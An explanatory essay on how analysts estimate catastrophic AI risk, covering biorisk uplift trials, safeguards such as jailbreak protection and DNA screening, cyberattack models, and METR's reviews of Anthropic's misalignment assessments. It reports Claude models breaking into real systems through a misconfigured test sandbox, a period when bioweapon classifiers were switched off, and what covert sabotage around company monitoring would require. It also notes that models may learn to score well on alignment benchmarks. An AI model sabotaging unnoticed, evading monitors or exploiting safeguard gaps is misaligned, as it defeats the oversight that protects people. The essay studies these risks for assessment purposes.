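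Experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, their median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, if models were protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the jailbreak protection as including a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private.

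These measures act on different factors. Jailbreak protection limits how much of a model's skill and knowledge a malicious user can obtain, while screening limits actuation. A combined estimate of 0.4% is useful to somebody who can adopt both measures, but it doesn't show how much the risk falls in a country that adopts one fully and the other only partly. The US has had a screening framework since 2023, but its update was still unfinished in 2026, so an estimate for the US could not simply assume that screening was in place.

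### Errors that come from mixing the factors

A test score describes performance under test conditions, but people often read it as a statement about ability in the world. For example, METR measures how long tasks take skilled humans, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Many readers took this time horizon to mean how long a model can work on its own. In a correction published by METR (2026), one of the main authors explained that it measures the amount of human labour involved, and that people overstate the precision of the figures. The score doesn't show whether a model with an eight-hour horizon would finish an eight-hour task in minutes, or whether it would fail one that depends on knowing a particular company's habits.

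The same mistake is more serious in biology. Non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, but CSIS stresses that this result concerns writing protocols, not producing viruses. An analyst who multiplied the baseline risk by 4.7 would be assuming that everyone with a feasible protocol could carry it out. The laboratory trial is good evidence against that assumption for complete novices using mid-2025 models, but not for trained biologists.

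Evaluators make the opposite error when they test a model without tools that its users will have. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A risk estimate based on the original score would have been too low by a factor of up to twenty.

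Giving a model every tool can change what a test measures. Gekker and colleagues consider a test of whether a model can discover flaws in software. If the model can search the web, it may find a published account of the flaw, in which case the test measures how well it uses other people's discoveries. If evaluators block web access, they remove something that almost every real attacker has. Which condition matters depends on the threat model, since an attacker looking for an unknown flaw cannot search for its description.

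Evaluators can also be wrong about which condition they tested. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests built by a partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It later searched roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection, but found no other case as severe. Until the connection was discovered, anyone using those results would have recorded the scores under "no internet" and estimated both the model's skill and its surroundings from a false description.

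People who estimate risk often assume that a physical barrier measured in a trial will last. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Nearly half of the model group's failures at the DNA task came from unworkable plans, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes responsible. The forecasters may be right, but their 7% estimate gives very little weight to this improvement and treats most of what stopped novices in 2025 as a lasting lack of manual skill.

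The need for manual skill may shrink. *Risky Business*, a survey of trends in AI and biology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are lowering barriers that used to take years of hands-on training to overcome. It suggests that fully automated research could be possible within a decade. In Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot, an older Claude model could not connect to the machine, but its successor did so in minutes less than a year later. Risk estimates should therefore state when any such barrier was assessed. NTI also points out that people in laboratories can notice and report suspicious work, so automation could remove a safeguard as well as an obstacle.

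A safeguard reduces risk only if it acts on the factor the threat depends on. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, answered well once the prompt supplied the missing facts. If a product has web search, an analyst who gives the filter full credit is treating a limit on the model's stored knowledge as a limit on all the knowledge it can use.

A risk estimate should give even a well-aimed safeguard no credit where it isn't running. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), these classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The remaining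 safeguard was vetting by outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less skilled kind of attacker that Anthropic's policy considers.

The gap seems to have done little harm. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check what people had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. For a risk estimate, though, the average exchange matters less than whether an attacker could have found the unprotected route. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor. An estimate that multiplied the risk by the share of requests the classifiers don't block would have been badly wrong for that attacker.

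### Models that estimate each step

Splitting a risk estimate into separate steps makes mistakes easier to find, because each mistake has to appear in one of the steps. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has built nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks this way. Each model divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimate how a given benchmark score would change these quantities. A computer then draws a value for each quantity from its range of uncertainty and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the risk estimate.

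An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to keep the quantities apart. Suppose 200 groups each attack twice a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $5 million of damage per success. The expected damage is

200 × 2 × 0.01 × $5 million = $20 million a year

If AI doubles both the success rate and the number of attacks each group can manage, the figure becomes $80 million. A test of whether the model makes an attack more likely to succeed would measure only the increase in success rate. The number of attacks doubles because AI saves the attackers time, which it does even when it is no better at hacking than they are.

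Such a model still depends on someone's judgement that a given benchmark score means, for example, a doubled chance of breaking in. This judgement is the hardest part of the estimate. Dividing an attack into stages doesn't provide evidence for it, but does make it explicit, so that trial results can later replace it.

Biology has fewer models of this kind and little data to put in them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that a confident answer requires both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it, and found that the studies then available were often speculative or weak in their methods. It also separated two threats that a single "biology" score would combine: language models that provide information and planning, and specialised tools that help design new organisms. The later trials with novices are mostly evidence about the first threat, while the work on computer-designed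 viruses, done by experts with a laboratory, is evidence about the second. So far, converting either kind of evidence into an annual risk has required asking people to estimate it, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

CSIS uses a metaphor instead of calculating risk. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials, people and access. Every actor starts with some of these rungs. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has most of them, and CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could help such states design and run enrichment plants. The same help would not bring an ordinary person closer to a bomb, because they lack centrifuges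 and uranium.

The ladder picture helps analysts avoid the common mistake of giving a model a single danger rating for all users. It is less helpful for combining effects into a risk estimate, because a rung is either there or missing, whereas real help makes success somewhat more likely. It also suggests that all rungs are alike, although a good document can sometimes replace reasoning and plutonium has no substitute. CSIS recommends recording which bottleneck a model weakens, what change in speed, scale or reliability follows, and which physical constraints remain. An analyst who filled in that list for several actors would have most of the inputs for a model like SaferAI's.

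For AI systems acting on their own, METR has borrowed the division between means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation. Its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, groups its findings under these three headings. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, and motive is why it might try. Motive corresponds to propensity, which misuse models usually don't need to include because the human attacker supplies it. Means covers both reasoning skill and information, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that doesn't know how its company's monitoring works from one that couldn't plan around it.

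### What METR's judgement of low risk rests on

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

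Anthropic's own argument that the models are safe has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Several others concern propensity, where Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Other claims are that monitoring, sandboxing and code review would probably stop an attempt to do harm. METR's agreement seems to rest largely on the first claim.

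Covert capability is mostly reasoning skill. To sabotage a research project unnoticed, a model would have to plan over many steps, predict what reviewers would check, and keep its story consistent. It would also need information about the monitoring, though a model working inside the company could probably find out a good deal. Lack of actuation would hardly limit it, because the threat model concerns systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. The judgement that risk is low therefore depends mainly on reasoning skill, which improves with each new model. That judgement may be sound for the models of July 2026 but provide almost no reassurance about their successors.

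METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities as one reason for considering its risk low. Such limits have since become harder to demonstrate. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its assessment of capability, and therefore of risk, mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed and had been a random sample, up to about 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed.

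For their limited October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A safety argument that has to fall back on monitoring when the models improve would start from that weaker level.

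In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives. A company that treated low risk as proof that it had not crossed the threshold would miss the warning.

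Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can yet assess the risk of losing control of AI much better than by informed judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She proposes that companies publish the evidence, because outsiders can't check a standard that consists of private opinion.

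### Multiplied errors and false precision

Separating the steps gives an estimator more numbers to get wrong, and errors multiply along with the numbers. Suppose a risk is the product of six inputs, each known to within a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the product is a factor of

3^√6 ≈ 15

either way. If all six err in the same direction, it is 3⁶, or 729. Small biases also build up. Somebody who puts each of six necessary steps at 70% when the true figure is 85% will report a 12% chance of success instead of 38%. Cautious experts asked about one obstacle after another could easily do this, and they may also forget that an attacker who fails at one step can look for another way round.

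A final risk estimate such as 0.37% looks far more exact than the inputs behind it. Partly for reasons like this, Gekker and colleagues prefer to base decisions on capability thresholds. Experts can agree in advance on what a model must do to cross a threshold, whereas a dispute over a risk estimate is likely to start just when somebody needs to act.

Asking for one overall probability doesn't remove the uncertainty. The forecasters in the survey about the laboratory trial gave a single probability without having to multiply anything, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Multiplying six inputs with threefold errors would give a range about as wide. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the middle half of answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. The headline figure of 0.3% hides this spread at least as much as a long calculation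 would, and readers can't tell from it whether two forecasters disagree about laboratory skill or about how many people want to start an epidemic.

Agreement among forecasters can also be mistaken for precision. After the forecasters learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their answers became much more similar. The middle half of forecasters expected between 6% and 7.5% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat. With 77 people in that group, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points, even if the forecasters knew the true success rate. The narrow range reflects how closely the forecasters agreed, and the result of a repeat could easily fall outside it.

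Some conclusions hold even when the inputs contain large errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's time horizons after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects every model equally changes the level of the horizons but not the trend. The trend could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

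Analysts can use a risk model to compare safeguards without knowing the overall level of risk. For example, screening DNA orders removes the same share of the risk that passes through DNA suppliers whether the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.03% or 3%, provided the screening works equally well in both cases. Analysts can also find out which input would change the ranking of safeguards if it were wrong. Some decisions, such as whether to release an AI model at all, do depend on the level of risk. For these, an honest estimate is a range stated with its assumptions, and the range may be too wide to settle the question.
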